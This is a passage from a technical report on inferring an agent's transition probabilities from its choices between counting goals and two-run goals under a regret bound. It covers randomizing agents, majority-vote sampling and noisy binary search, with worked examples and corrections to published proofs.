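If the agent picks the run of failures, r/n can be below α by at most the same amount. Regret can therefore shift the located ratio by up to |log(1 − δ)|/(n |log p|). Converting the ratio to p largely cancels the factor |log p|, so the shift in p is less than about |log(1 − δ)|/n (derived in this report).

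This shift is small even for a poor agent. At δ = 0.5 and n = 100, the robot can choose either branch only at r = 41, where the run of failures is 0.965 times as likely as the run of successes. At r = 40 or r = 42, the wrong choice would cut the chance of success by more than 60%. The switch can therefore move by one step at most, so the estimate is either 0.348 or 0.352. With counting goals, the same agent could shift the estimate by 0.02 (calculated here).

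Each extra success in the run multiplies the run's probability by p, so the probabilities of the two branches soon differ by a large factor. In a counting goal with 100 attempts, by contrast, raising k by one moves at most about 8% of the probability from one side to the other. An agent with a fixed regret can therefore make mistakes over a range of k that grows like √n, while in a two-run goal the range of r over which it can make mistakes does not depend on n.

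Cifuentes proves the suboptimal case for deterministic policies with δ below one half. The restriction on δ comes from the opening question. An imperfect agent may bet on one failure even when p is above one half, but if δ is below one half, it can do so only when p is below two thirds. The ratio α can then be as large as 2.7, so Cifuentes allows runs of up to 3n successes, which raises the depth to 6n + 1. Cifuentes says the restriction only simplifies the proof and the technique probably works for any δ. The printed proof drops the factor |log p| from the shift and has a stray 1/n in its final formula, but correcting these errors does not change the rate of O(log n/n).

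A different opening question removes the restriction (worked out here). The observer first asks the agent to choose between n successes and n failures. If the agent picks failures, then (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ (1 − δ)pⁿ, so p is below 0.512 even when δ = 0.99 and n = 100. The run of successes then never has to exceed n, the depth stays at 2n + 1, and the argument holds for every δ below 1. The answer also gives one end of the binary search. For the robot, the search continues with r = 50, 25, 37, 43, 40, 41 and 42, for a total of eight queries if it never errs.

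### What longer runs revealed in an experiment

Richens and colleagues used two-run goals in their experiments. They trained agents on random walks through an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, then recovered each agent's transition probabilities at goal depths from 10 to 600. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the mean error was 0.066 at depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.032 at depth 100, then barely changed, reaching 0.031 at depth 600. For agents trained on only 500 steps, the error started at 0.171 and levelled off at 0.155.

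The plateau comes from error in the agents' own models. These agents had an explicit model of the environment and picked a branch by comparing pʳ with (1 − p)ˢ, using the model's value of p. Longer goals recovered that value more precisely but could not correct it. Ten thousand steps give each of the 100 state-action pairs about 100 trials on average, and an estimate of p = 0.2 from 100 trials has a standard error of 0.04 (calculated here), similar to the error that remained. The experiment therefore supports the method as a way to read out what an agent has learned, but it does not show that an agent without an explicit model could handle such goals.

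### Both branches almost always fail

The main weakness of two-run goals is that the agent will almost never achieve them. At r = 41 and s = 100, the robot's run of successes has probability 2.03 × 10⁻¹⁹ and its run of failures 1.96 × 10⁻¹⁹ (calculated here). With 10,000 attempts, the probabilities near the switch are about 10⁻¹⁸⁷¹.

The regret bound still forces the right choice, because it concerns relative differences. Nayebi proves that when an agent chooses between two options with success probabilities u₁ and u₂, its regret equals the probability of the wrong choice multiplied by

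|u₁ − u₂| / max(u₁, u₂).

At r = 42 the two probabilities differ by only 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁹, but this fraction is 0.64. A deterministic agent that chooses wrongly therefore has a regret of 0.64, the same as if the options succeeded with probabilities 1 and 0.36.

An agent that responds to absolute differences would treat the two branches as equal. A softmax agent would do this unless it were extraordinarily sensitive, because its odds depend on the difference in value. Any agent that estimates each branch's chance of success with an error of 0.001 would do the same, because it couldn't distinguish either estimate from zero. An agent can avoid this problem by comparing logarithms, as the observer does, but it needs a reason to do so. Training by trial and error is unlikely to provide one, because the agent would have to try either branch about 5 × 10¹⁸ times to expect a single success.

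For the same reason, the observer cannot measure the agent's regret on these goals by watching it succeed or fail. The bound has to be assumed, or calculated by someone who already knows p.

Shorter runs are a reasonable compromise. With n = 10, the switch falls between r = 4 and r = 5, and the better branch succeeds about 1.5% of the time at r = 4. A perfect agent's choices then narrow p to between 0.346 and 0.382. With counting goals of ten attempts, the range would be about 0.26 to 0.35 (calculated here).

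### Choosing between the two kinds of goal

The figures below use 100 attempts and p = 0.35 unless the table gives another value. All were calculated for this report, and the two-run figures assume that the observer starts with a run of n successes against a run of n failures.

| | Counting goal | Two-run goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sequences to write out | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 2 |
| Depth | 201 | up to 201 |
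| Queries with binary search | 7 | 8 |
| Range of p left by a perfect agent | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| Largest error at δ = 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Largest error at δ = 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Attempts needed to tell p = 0.001 from 0 | 693 | 6,905 |
| Success probability of the better branch near the switch | at least 0.5 | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

The same δ is a much stronger assumption about a two-run goal than about a counting goal, so the errors in the table make two-run goals look better for poor agents than they are. An agent can have a regret of 0.5 on counting goals if it has a rough idea of how many successes to expect. To have the same regret on two-run goals, it must estimate the ratio of the probabilities of two nearly impossible events to within a factor of two. If it estimated p as 0.37 instead of 0.35, it would switch after r = 46, when the run of successes would actually be less than a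 hundredth as likely as the run of failures (calculated here).

Agents that handle other temporal goals well may fail this test. In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) found that agents generalize better to new tasks if they work on one sub-goal at a time and use learned values to choose the next. Jackermeier and colleagues warn that such agents can be short-sighted, like a robot that completes its first task in a room whose door locks behind it. In a two-run goal, both opening actions are equally easy. An agent that looked ahead only as far as the first attempt would see a 65% chance of failure and a 35% chance of success. It would choose the run of failures whatever the value of r, so the observer would learn only that p is below one half.

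Letcher, Richens and colleagues describe single-step goals as the more realistic setting, but their method needs the agent's Q-values. For an observer who sees only first actions, the two-run goal is most useful when the agent calculates with an explicit model and accepts goals only as written-out sequences. If the agent has learned from experience and understands counts, a counting goal is safer, because one of its branches always has at least an even chance of success.

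## A randomizing agent whose action probabilities are visible

When a deterministic agent picks a branch of a counting goal, the regret bound implies an inequality between the two branches' chances of success. This inference fails if the agent may randomize. For example, "more than 20" successes in 20 attempts is impossible, but a robot that picks this branch a fifth of the time, and "at most 20" otherwise, still succeeds 80% as often as possible, so its regret is only 0.2. For any δ above zero, an observer who sees one opening action therefore cannot rule out any value of p.

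The regret bound limits how often the agent picks the worse branch, so an observer who can read the action probabilities directly, instead of estimating them from samples, can still recover p.

### What a wrong choice costs

Let u₁ and u₂ be the best success probabilities of the two branches, and let w be the *wrong-choice probability*, the probability with which the agent takes the less promising one. If the agent then carries out its chosen branch as well as possible, it succeeds with probability

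(1 − w) × max(u₁, u₂) + w × min(u₁, u₂) = max(u₁, u₂) − w × |u₁ − u₂|.

The best policy succeeds with probability max(u₁, u₂). Dividing by that and subtracting the result from 1 gives the agent's regret on this goal:

δ = w × |u₁ − u₂| / max(u₁, u₂).

This is the identity from Nayebi that explained why wrong choices are penalized so heavily in two-run goals. An agent has higher regret than the formula gives if it carries out the attempts badly or sometimes opens with a third action that belongs to neither branch. The formula therefore gives the largest possible w for an agent whose regret is at most δ.

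The success probability falls linearly as w rises, so no mixture does better than always taking the better branch. A perfect agent therefore randomizes only when both branches are equally likely to succeed.

The two branches of a counting goal have success probabilities that add up to 1. If the better one succeeds with probability 1/2 + m, the other succeeds with probability 1/2 − m, and the identity becomes

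w = δ(1 + 2m)/(4m).

For the robot with p = 0.35, 20 attempts and δ = 0.2, the limits are as follows (calculated here):

| k | Better branch | Its success probability | m | Largest w allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | more than 4 | 0.882 | 0.382 | 0.23 |
| 5 | more than 5 | 0.755 | 0.255 | 0.30 |
| 6 | more than 6 | 0.583 | 0.083 | 0.70 |
| 7 | at most 7 | 0.601 | 0.101 | 0.59 |
| 8 | at most 8 | 0.762 | 0.262 | 0.29 |
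| 10 | at most 10 | 0.947 | 0.447 | 0.21 |
| 20 | at most 20 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

The limit falls to δ far from the median, but no lower. Near the median, the robot can prefer the worse branch without exceeding the regret bound.

### Where the agent must favour the better branch

An agent *favours* a branch if it takes that branch more often than the other. For the agent to be forced to favour the better branch, the largest allowed w must be below one half:

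δ(1 + 2m)/(4m) < 1/2, which holds when m > δ/(2(1 − δ)).

The indifference band for a randomizing agent consists of the values of k whose m is at or below the limit. With δ = 0.2 the limit is 0.125, so the band contains only k = 6 and k = 7.

The same condition can be put in a form that applies to any goal with two branches. Suppose the agent takes the worse branch at least as often as the better one. Its success probability is then at most the average of u₁ and u₂, so the regret bound requires

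min(u₁, u₂) ≥ (1 − 2δ) × max(u₁, u₂).

This is the condition under which a deterministic agent with regret 2δ could pick the worse branch, so an observer can treat the favoured branch as that agent's choice (derived here). Binary search for the switch point also works if δ is below one half, and with visible probabilities it takes no more queries than before.

### Theorem 2 of Cifuentes

Cifuentes gives a direct proof for randomizing agents. The estimator uses x, the largest k at which the agent takes "more than k" at least as often as "at most k". At the next value, x + 1, the agent favours "at most x + 1". Neither choice can go against a branch that is better by more than the band allows, so

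P(X > x) ≥ α and P(X ≤ x + 1) ≥ α,

where X is again the binomial number of successes and

α = 1/2 − δ/(2(1 − δ)) = (1 − 2δ)/(2(1 − δ)).

The next step is to show that x cannot be far from the mean np. For this Cifuentes uses a Bernstein inequality in place of the Chebyshev inequality. Writing σ² = np(1 − p) for the variance, the probability that X lands at least t above its mean is at most

exp(−t² / (2σ² + 2t/3)),

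and the same limit applies below the mean. Cifuentes states the inequality for any random variable, which is too broad. It does hold for a sum of independent terms that are each 0 or 1, and the proof needs it only for such a sum.

Let L = log(1/α), with natural logarithms, and choose the distance

t* = √(2σ²L) + 2L/3.

Squaring t* shows that t*² is greater than L × (2σ² + 2t*/3), so the exponential is below e^(−L), which is α. The chance of a count at least t* above the mean is therefore less than α. If x were that far above the mean, P(X > x) would be less than α too, which contradicts the first condition. The second condition rules out x + 1 being t* or more below the mean. So x is within t* + 1 of np, and dividing by n gives Theorem 2:

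|x/n − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p)L/n) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, with L = log(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

The result holds for any δ below one half, provided the regret bound covers goals of depth 2n + 1. For a fixed δ, the error shrinks like 1/√n.

Cifuentes illustrates the proof with p = 0.35, n = 20 and δ = 0.2. The robot must favour "more than k" up to k = 5 and "at most k" from k = 8, but it may favour either at k = 6 and k = 7. The estimator x can therefore be 5, 6 or 7, which gives estimates of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35 and a largest error of 0.10. For the same numbers, L is 0.98 and the three terms of the bound are 0.149, 0.033 and 0.050, which sum to 0.23 (calculated here).

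Using (x + 1)/n as the estimate easily removes part of the gap. Cifuentes uses x, the last k at which the agent favours "more than", but the switch point in the deterministic case is one step higher. With the change, the possible estimates are 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, and the largest error is 0.05. The bound also loses its last term, 1/n, which leaves 0.18. The change also helps with impossible transitions, where p = 0. The agent then favours "at most 0" from the start, so x is −1 and Cifuentes's estimate is slightly negative, while (x + 1)/n gives exactly 0. These calculations are this report's own.

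### The cost of randomizing

How much accuracy does the observer lose? Since the favoured branch behaves like the choice of a deterministic agent with regret 2δ, the error bound of Richens and colleagues applies to (x + 1)/n with 2δ in place of δ:

√(p(1 − p)/(n(1 − 2δ))).

In the example this is 0.14, tighter than Theorem 2. With 100 attempts and p = 0.35, the comparison is as follows (all calculated here):

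| Regret δ of the randomizing agent | Deterministic agent it resembles | Possible switch points x + 1 | Theorem 2 | Chebyshev bound with 2δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 35 | 0.071 | 0.048 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 34 to 36 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 33 to 37 | 0.088 | 0.067 |
| 0.45 | 0.9 | 29 to 41 | 0.130 | 0.151 |
| 0.495 | 0.99 | 24 to 46 | 0.186 | 0.477 |

The Bernstein step gives a tighter bound than Chebyshev only for poor agents. As δ approaches one half, the Chebyshev bound grows like 1/√(1 − 2δ), while the main term of Theorem 2 grows only like the square root of a logarithm. For long goals, the two cross at a δ of about 0.30.

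The better inequality would also help in the deterministic case, because it does not depend on randomizing. For a deterministic agent with δ = 0.99 and 100 attempts at p = 0.35, it lowers the guaranteed error from 0.477 to 0.176 (calculated here).

The general bounds for both kinds of agent shrink like 1/√n, and the sharper estimate for small regret, with its terms of order δ/√n and 1/n, still holds under randomization once δ is doubled. Cifuentes's claim that allowing randomization slows the rate of convergence therefore seems too pessimistic. Randomization does double the regret in the estimate and, more seriously, the bounds no longer cover agents with δ of one half or more.

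### A coin toss can be informative

Theorem 2 uses only which branch the agent favours, but an observer who can see the exact probabilities can learn more. Suppose the robot, known to have δ = 0.2, takes each branch with probability 0.5 at k = 7. The identity then puts P(X ≤ 7) between 0.375 and 0.625, so p is between about 0.34 and 0.41. If the robot always took "at most 7", the observer would learn only that p is below about 0.39 (both calculated here).

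Here an even split narrows p down more than a firm choice does. An agent with a low δ can split evenly only when the branches are nearly tied, so an even split shows that they are. A higher δ allows an even split over a wider range of p, which makes it weaker evidence.

### Why the regret must be below one half

An agent that tosses a fair coin on every counting goal has w = 1/2, so its regret is

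2m/(1 + 2m).

Since m is at most 1/2, this is at most 1/2, with equality only when one branch is impossible. The coin-tosser therefore satisfies a regret bound of δ = 1/2 in every environment. Its answers are the same in every environment, so they contain no information about p, however many attempts the goals allow.

Even with a regret of 0.9, a deterministic agent has to avoid the nearly hopeless branches, while a randomizing agent with a regret of 0.5 does not have to avoid any branch.

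Cifuentes attributes the restriction to the either-or form of the goals. Goals with more branches would indeed defeat the simple coin-tosser. Suppose the possible counts are divided into ten ranges, each with its own opening signal, and one range is almost certain to contain the result. An agent with δ = 1/2 must then choose that range at least about half the time. At most two ranges can be chosen that often, so the observer can rule out the other eight.

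But no choice of goals removes the limit altogether (argument made here). For example, pressing right might work 35% of the time in one corridor and 80% of the time in another. For each goal, a robot tosses a coin once. On heads it follows the best plan for the first corridor, and on tails the best plan for the second. Whichever corridor it is in, it follows the right plan half the time, so it succeeds at least half as often as it would by always following that plan. Its regret is therefore at most 1/2 on every goal, of any form or depth.

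The robot follows the same rule in both corridors. The single coin toss can be rewritten as action probabilities that depend on the history, because the history includes the robot's own earlier actions. These probabilities are the same in both corridors, so even an observer who could read the entire policy could not tell whether p is 0.35 or 0.80. More elaborate goals could at best narrow the possibilities to a short list.

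The doubling of the regret also affects other results. Lu and colleagues assume a deterministic agent with δ below one half for their exact-count goals. If the agent randomizes and the observer reads the branch it favours, the same argument needs δ below one quarter (derived here).

### Two-run goals

Cifuentes proves the bound for two-run goals only when the agent is deterministic. The rule about favoured branches extends the bound to randomizing agents. The calculations that follow are this report's own. The agent must favour the better branch once the smaller success probability divided by the larger falls below 1 − 2δ.

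With p = 0.35 and δ = 0.2, that threshold is 0.6. For a run of r successes against a run of 100 failures, the ratio is 0.34 at r = 40, 0.965 at r = 41 and 0.36 at r = 42. The robot must therefore favour the run of successes when r is at most 40 and the run of failures when r is at least 42, so the indifference band contains only r = 41.

As in the deterministic case, the width of the band does not depend on the number of attempts. The band extends about

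|log(1 − 2δ)| / |log p|

steps on either side of the point where the branches are tied. At δ = 0.4 the band contains three values of r, and at δ = 0.49 it contains seven. With 100 attempts and δ = 0.4, the estimate of p is off by at most about 0.006, compared with 0.05 for the counting goal.

The limit of one half still applies, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two runs never has a regret above 1/2.

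### Knowing less, but not nothing

One reason for an agent to randomize, even if mixing never improves its chances, is that it doesn't know which environment it is in. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) contains a small example. A familiar action always pays 1/2, while an untried one pays 1 in one environment and 0 in another. An agent that always takes the familiar action can fall short of the best payoff by 1/2. If it takes each action half the time, its average shortfall is 1/4 in either environment. The paper measures regret as this difference in payoff. If regret is instead measured as a proportion of the best payoff, the best mixture takes the untried action a third of the time and reduces the worst-case regret from 1/2 to 1/3 (calculated here).

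The same thing can happen with counting goals. Suppose the robot knows that p is either 0.3 or 0.4 but not which. With 20 attempts, the two values call for different choices only at k = 6 and k = 7. Even the most cautious deterministic robot can then have a regret of up to 0.36. A randomizing robot can keep its regret to 0.23 in either case by mixing its choices in the right proportions (calculated here). An observer who knew only that δ was at most 0.25 could not use that robot's answers to tell the two values apart.

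Cifuentes suggests, by analogy with randomized algorithms, that a randomizing agent can get by with a shallower understanding of its task. The Miller–Rabin test checks whether a number is prime using random trials and fairly elementary facts about arithmetic, while the deterministic AKS algorithm relies on deeper results about polynomials. Similarly, an algorithm can test whether a complicated polynomial is always zero by evaluating it at random points, while the best deterministic methods are less efficient and need more knowledge of the polynomial's structure.

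The comparison is suggestive, but randomness serves a different purpose in each case. Repeating the Miller–Rabin test with new random numbers makes a wrong answer as unlikely as one wishes. The robot gets only one opening move. Randomizing that move only spreads the loss caused by the robot's ignorance across the environments it cannot tell apart, without bringing the robot closer to the right answer.

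Treating the two values of p alike leads to more regret on longer goals. With 200 attempts, the expected counts under p = 0.3 and p = 0.4 are 60 and 80, and the distributions of counts overlap much less. At a dividing line of about 70, even the best mixture has a regret of about 0.46 in one case or the other (calculated here). A robot that keeps its regret below 0.25 on goals of that length must therefore use different action probabilities for the two values. The same holds for any two different values of p and any δ below one half, provided the regret bound covers long enough goals.

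## A randomizing agent seen only through its choices

Randomizing agents are the normal case in machine learning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) treats a policy that returns a probability for each action as standard, and a deterministic policy as the special case in which one action has probability 1. An observer who cannot read these probabilities has to repeat each query to learn which action the agent is most likely to choose.

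In the example worked out below, sampling the agent's choice 67 times per query is enough if its regret is at most 0.1. The number of samples needed hardly depends on how accurately the observer wants to know p, but it rises steeply as the regret approaches one half.

### Nearly even choices

The estimator that Cifuentes uses for visible probabilities depends on comparing the two action probabilities exactly, and samples only give estimates of them.

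For a counting goal with 1,000 attempts, p = 0.35 and δ = 0.1, the indifference band runs from k = 348 to k = 351 if the probabilities are visible. Just outside it, at k = 347, the robot must favour "more than 347", but it may take that branch with a probability of only 0.56. For a slightly different p, the probability at the edge of the band could be 0.501. Telling 0.501 from 0.499 with 95% confidence would take about 1.5 million samples by the inequality used below (all these figures were calculated for this report). Because the observer does not know p, it cannot rule out a probability even closer to 0.5, so no fixed number of samples is enough.

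A cleverer test would not help. In *Noisy binary search and its applications*, Karp and Kleinberg (2007) considered a coin whose chance of heads differs from one half by an unknown amount ε. They proved that the average number of tosses needed to find out which side it favours grows at least as fast as log log(1/ε)/ε² as ε shrinks.

The observer does not have to judge the close cases correctly. If the robot's answers at k = 347 send the search in the wrong direction, it ends with an estimate of about 0.347 instead of one between 0.348 and 0.352. The error is small because nearly even choices outside the band occur only close to it.

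### A majority vote with a margin

This report's remedy is to widen the band until the agent's preference outside it is strong enough to detect. The observer picks a *majority margin* γ and relies on the agent's answers only where the regret bound guarantees that the agent takes the better branch with probability at least 1/2 + γ.

As before, let the better branch succeed with probability 1/2 + m. By the wrong-choice identity, the agent takes the worse branch with probability at most δ(1 + 2m)/(4m). Requiring this to be no more than 1/2 − γ and solving for m gives

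m ≥ δ / (2(1 − δ − 2γ)).

The widened band is the set of values of k for which m is below this value. When γ = 0, it is the band for visible probabilities. The margin must be smaller than 1/2 − δ because the agent may take the worse branch with probability δ even when that branch is hopeless.

At each k in the binary search, the observer puts the query R times and goes with the majority. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the share of one answer in a set of independent samples can stray from its expected value. The chance that the share falls short by γ or more is at most e^(−2Rγ²), so this is also the largest chance that the majority is wrong at a k outside the widened band. Over Q queries the chances add up to at most Q times as much. To keep the total below a failure chance η, the observer needs

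R ≥ ln(Q/η) / (2γ²).

If every majority outside the band is right, the search ends as it did for visible probabilities, with two neighbouring values of k between which the answer flips. The proof of Theorem 2 then applies with the wider band. In its error bound, L becomes log(1/α) with

α = (1 − 2δ − 2γ) / (2(1 − δ − 2γ)).

For δ = 0.1, γ = 0.2, 1,000 attempts and a failure chance of 0.05, binary search takes ten queries. Each query needs ln(200)/0.08 samples, which rounds up to 67, so the total is 670. Here α is 0.4 and L is 0.92, so for p = 0.35 the error is at most about 0.022 with probability at least 95%.

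Both steps are conservative. Under the exact binomial probabilities, the search must end with a switch point between 346 and 354, so the error is at most 0.004, and 39 samples per query, or 390 in total, would keep the chance of failure below 5% (calculated here).

An agent with more than two actions may sometimes start with one that belongs to neither branch. The observer can ignore those cases and compare how often the agent starts with each branch's action. The number of samples needed stays the same, because a first action that is bound to fail uses up more of the agent's permitted regret than choosing the wrong branch does (derived here).

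The same calculation can be put as a rule for any either-or goal. Outside the widened band, the majority answer of a randomizing agent with regret δ behaves like the choice of a deterministic agent with regret

2δ / (1 − 2γ).

In the example this is one third. With γ = 0 it is 2δ, the same as when the probabilities are visible. Under this rule, the earlier results for deterministic agents apply, including the Chebyshev bound, which gives 0.018 in the example instead of 0.022. The rule also covers two-run goals. With 100 attempts, p = 0.35, δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.2, the majority of the robot's choices may favor either option only at run length r = 41. The search takes eight queries of 64 samples, or 512 samples in all, and the estimate is off by at most about 0.002 (calculated here).

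### What drives the number of samples

R does not depend on the desired accuracy, because the observer makes the estimate more accurate by setting longer goals, and the samples only have to show which action the agent favors. Raising the number of attempts in a goal from 1,000 to a million shrinks the error bound by a factor of more than 30, and the longer goal takes 20 queries of 75 samples, or 1,500 samples in all (calculated here). The regret bound would have to hold at depth 2,000,001. Estimators that use the action probabilities themselves, such as the sum in Nayebi, lack this advantage because they need an accurate value for each probability.

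Watching the robot press right 670 times and counting its moves would give a 95% margin of error of about 0.036, nine times the largest error of the majority vote (calculated here). The majority vote can be this much more accurate only because the agent already has the information. To keep its regret below 0.1 on goals with 1,000 attempts, the agent must act as if it knew p to within a few thousandths.

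Recovering a whole environment adds little to the number of samples each query needs. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities, which take 20,000 queries at ten each. For all the majorities to be right with 95% probability, each query needs 162 samples, or 3.24 million in total. If each action has at most five possible outcomes, asking about k = 0 first cuts this to 7,000 queries of 149 samples, or about 1.04 million samples (calculated here).

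The agent's regret has a far larger effect. A convenient choice for γ is half its upper limit, or (1 − 2δ)/4, which is what the example used. The widened band then consists of the values of k with m below δ, and the number of samples per query is

8 ln(Q/η) / (1 − 2δ)².

For 1,000 attempts, p = 0.35 and a failure chance of 0.05, this gives the following (all calculated here):

| Regret δ | Margin γ | Samples per query | Samples in all | Error bound | Largest error by exact probabilities |
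| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 67 | 670 | 0.022 | 0.004 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 170 | 1,700 | 0.027 | 0.010 |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 1,060 | 10,600 | 0.035 | 0.019 |
| 0.45 | 0.025 | 4,239 | 42,390 | 0.040 | 0.025 |
| 0.49 | 0.005 | 105,967 | 1,059,670 | 0.050 | 0.035 |

Between the first row and the last, the error bound a little more than doubles, while the number of samples grows about 1,600 times. An agent with a regret of 0.49 may choose the worse branch 49% of the time on every query, even when the other branch is clearly better. The observer then has to detect a preference of 51 to 49, and no choice of γ avoids this. At δ = 0.5 the agent may choose both branches equally often, leaving no preference to detect.

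For a fixed δ, the observer can take fewer samples by accepting a larger error bound. With δ = 0.1, raising γ from 0.2 to 0.3 cuts the samples per query from 67 to 30 and raises the error bound only from 0.022 to 0.024. Raising γ further to 0.39 saves only 12 more samples and raises the bound to 0.036 (calculated here).

### Stopping early

Repeating every query 67 times is wasteful, because most early queries are easy. In the example, the search begins at k = 499, where "at most 499" is almost certain to succeed. The robot picks it at least 90% of the time, so a few samples are enough to show a clear lead.

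The observer can instead repeat a query until the robot has chosen one action seven more times than the other. If the robot takes the better action with probability 0.7, the chance that the worse action gets seven ahead first is 1/(1 + (7/3)⁷), or 0.0026. Over ten queries, the chance of at least one such error is less than 0.03. The rule takes about 9 samples on average when the robot chooses the better action 90% of the time, about 17 when it does so 70% of the time, and 49 when it chooses either action with equal probability. With p = 0.35, six of the ten queries fall outside the widened band, and the whole search takes at most about 250 samples on average instead of 670 (all calculated here).

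Fair coin tosses add so few questions because the observer accepts either answer inside the band. Karp and Kleinberg also give a test for the harder task of finding which side a coin favours when its bias may be arbitrarily small. The test runs in phases, each using more tosses than the last to detect a smaller bias, and stops once the count of heads is clearly lopsided. No single upper limit on the test's average length holds for every coin, but the observer has such a limit because of the margin γ.

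### Reusing evidence across thresholds

Repetition also wastes information because the search keeps only the majority answer from each query. A vote of 34 to 33 counts as much as one of 67 to 0, and later queries can't correct a wrong answer. Each of the ten answers therefore has to be nearly certain before the next query begins.

*Noisy binary search* avoids this by treating every answer as evidence about the final result. Burnashev and Zigangirov gave an early version in *An Interval Estimation Problem for Controlled Observations* (1974). They looked for an unknown number between 0 and 1 using measurements whose outcome probabilities depend only on which side of the measured point the number lies. *Thompson Sampling Guided Stochastic Searching on the Line for Deceptive Environments* (2017) traces the idea further back, to Horstein.

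Suppose the robot takes the worse branch exactly 30% of the time at every k. The observer starts by giving equal weight to all 1,001 possible switch points. The first query is at the middle, k = 499, and the robot answers "at most 499". The observer multiplies the weight of every switch point up to 499 by 1.4 and the weight of every higher one by 0.6, so the lower half now holds 70% of the total. The observer then queries the new midpoint of the weights, near k = 357, rather than repeating the first query. If the robot answers "more than 357", the midpoint moves back up to about 459 (calculated here).

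No single answer has to be reliable. If "more than 357" was a mistake, the next answers will mostly be "at most", and the weight will move back to lower switch points. An answer at k = 499 counts against every switch point above 499 for the rest of the search.

*Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) gives a formula for the method of Burnashev and Zigangirov. By that formula, the method needs about 131 answers on average for this idealized robot. Fixed repetition needs 670 by Hoeffding's inequality or 390 by the exact probabilities, and stopping at a lead of seven needs about 174 (all calculated here). So most of the saving at this length comes from stopping early, and a smaller part comes from reusing the evidence.

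Karp and Kleinberg removed the assumption of a fixed error rate. They consider a row of coins ordered by their chance of heads. The searcher does not know these chances and must find where they cross a target such as one half. In one of their examples, a new tennis player finds a place in a club's ranking by playing its members. The result of a match is informative against a much weaker or much stronger opponent but is a coin toss against an equal. In the present problem, each k is a coin, and heads means the agent picks "at most k".

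Repetition works only if the chance of error in each of the roughly log n comparisons is of order 1/log n, which multiplies the number of tosses by a factor of order log log n. Karp and Kleinberg give two methods that avoid this factor. The first keeps a weight for every gap between neighbouring coins, much like the weights above, but changes them in smaller steps. The second is a binary search that can backtrack. At every stage it tosses the coin at each end of the current range twice, and if both tosses at one end contradict the choice of that range, it returns to the previous, wider one.

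A factor of log log n is tiny for any realistic goal, and both methods introduce large constants to remove it. Gretta and Price estimate that the better of the two beats plain repetition only when the number of coins has about a hundred billion digits. In their simulations with 1,000 coins and a margin of 0.1, the retreating search needed more than 2.9 million tosses, while the other methods needed fewer than 6,000.

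Their own method uses most of its tosses on the full weight updates. A search that has run long enough has spent a fair share of its time at acceptable places, so the method then tests a few evenly spaced entries from the list of places visited. In theory, for 1,000 coins and a failure chance of 0.05, the main term in its number of tosses is about a fifth of the one for repetition (calculated here from their formulas), but the lower-order terms cancel most of that advantage. In the simulations, the method began to need fewer tosses than plain repetition at around 1,000 coins, and with a billion coins it needed 2.3 times fewer.

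For goals with up to about 1,000 attempts, an observer loses little by using repetition, especially with early stopping. For longer goals, the newer method is better if its assumptions hold.

### Assumptions that a regret bound does not supply

The oldest methods assume that every answer is wrong with the same known probability. *The Influence of Shape Constraints on the Thresholding Bandit Problem* (2020) points out that this assumption fails when some options are harder than others to compare with the target. The regret bound allows such differences. In the example, it lets the robot choose wrongly up to 10% of the time at k = 499, 18% at k = 342 and 44% at k = 347 (calculated here). *Generalized Probabilistic Bisection for Stochastic Root-Finding* (2017) warns that the standard method may fail completely if the searcher does not know the error rates, and proposes learning them during the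 search from batches of repeated queries.

Another approach is to turn an unknown error rate into one with a known upper limit. *Probabilistic Bisection Converges Almost as Quickly as Stochastic Approximation* (2016) does this by repeating each query until the running total of the answers crosses a boundary before updating the weights. A regret bound already gives the observer such a limit outside the widened band. The observer can safely assume a 30% error rate throughout that region, since answers more reliable than assumed only speed up the search.

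Inside the band, however, the agent may be wrong more than half the time. At k = 350 the two branches succeed with probabilities of about 0.51 and 0.49, so the robot could always take the worse one and lose less than 6% of the attainable success. Repeating the query would then make the observer increasingly certain of the wrong answer. This does not harm the majority vote, because a wrong answer inside the band still leads to an estimate within the error bound.

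Karp and Kleinberg, and later Gretta and Price, do not assume a fixed error rate, but they require the coins to be ordered by their chance of heads. Tennis opponents ranked by strength fit this requirement, because a stronger opponent wins more often. The agent would fit it if it became steadily more likely to choose "at most k" as k rises. Most sensible agents would behave this way, but a regret bound does not guarantee it, because it limits the mistakes at each k separately. The robot could choose "at most k" every time at k = 400 and only 90% of the time at k = 500. It could also always choose "at most 349" and always choose "more than 350", which contradict each other, without its regret exceeding 0.1 (calculated here).

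The first of these reversals is harmless, since both answers still lean the right way. The second affects the proof, because Gretta and Price use the ordering to limit how far a query close to the target can set the search back on average. That limit no longer holds if the robot's answers near the switch point can be firmly wrong. The method might still work, because it would keep returning to the neighbourhood of the band, but their theorem does not guarantee it. The majority vote doesn't need the ordering, because it uses only the agent's preference at the values of k that the observer asks about. It is therefore the safer choice for an observer who knows only δ about the agent.

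### What repetition cannot repair

More samples show the agent's tendencies more precisely, but this doesn't help if the agent is consistently wrong. Suppose the robot acts as though p were 0.40 when it is 0.35. For goals with 1,000 attempts, its majority answer switches at about k = 400, so the observer reports 0.40 with great confidence. At k = 375 the robot bets on "more than 375", which succeeds less than 5% of the time, so its regret there is about 0.95 instead of the assumed 0.1 (calculated here).

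The observer cannot detect this mistake from the answers alone, because a competent robot would give the same ones in a corridor where p really is 0.40. The observer can find it only by comparing the estimate with the environment, for example by letting the robot carry out some of its attempts. Without such a check, it is safer to read the estimate as the agent's own model, right or wrong, as in the second version of the theorem by Richens and colleagues.

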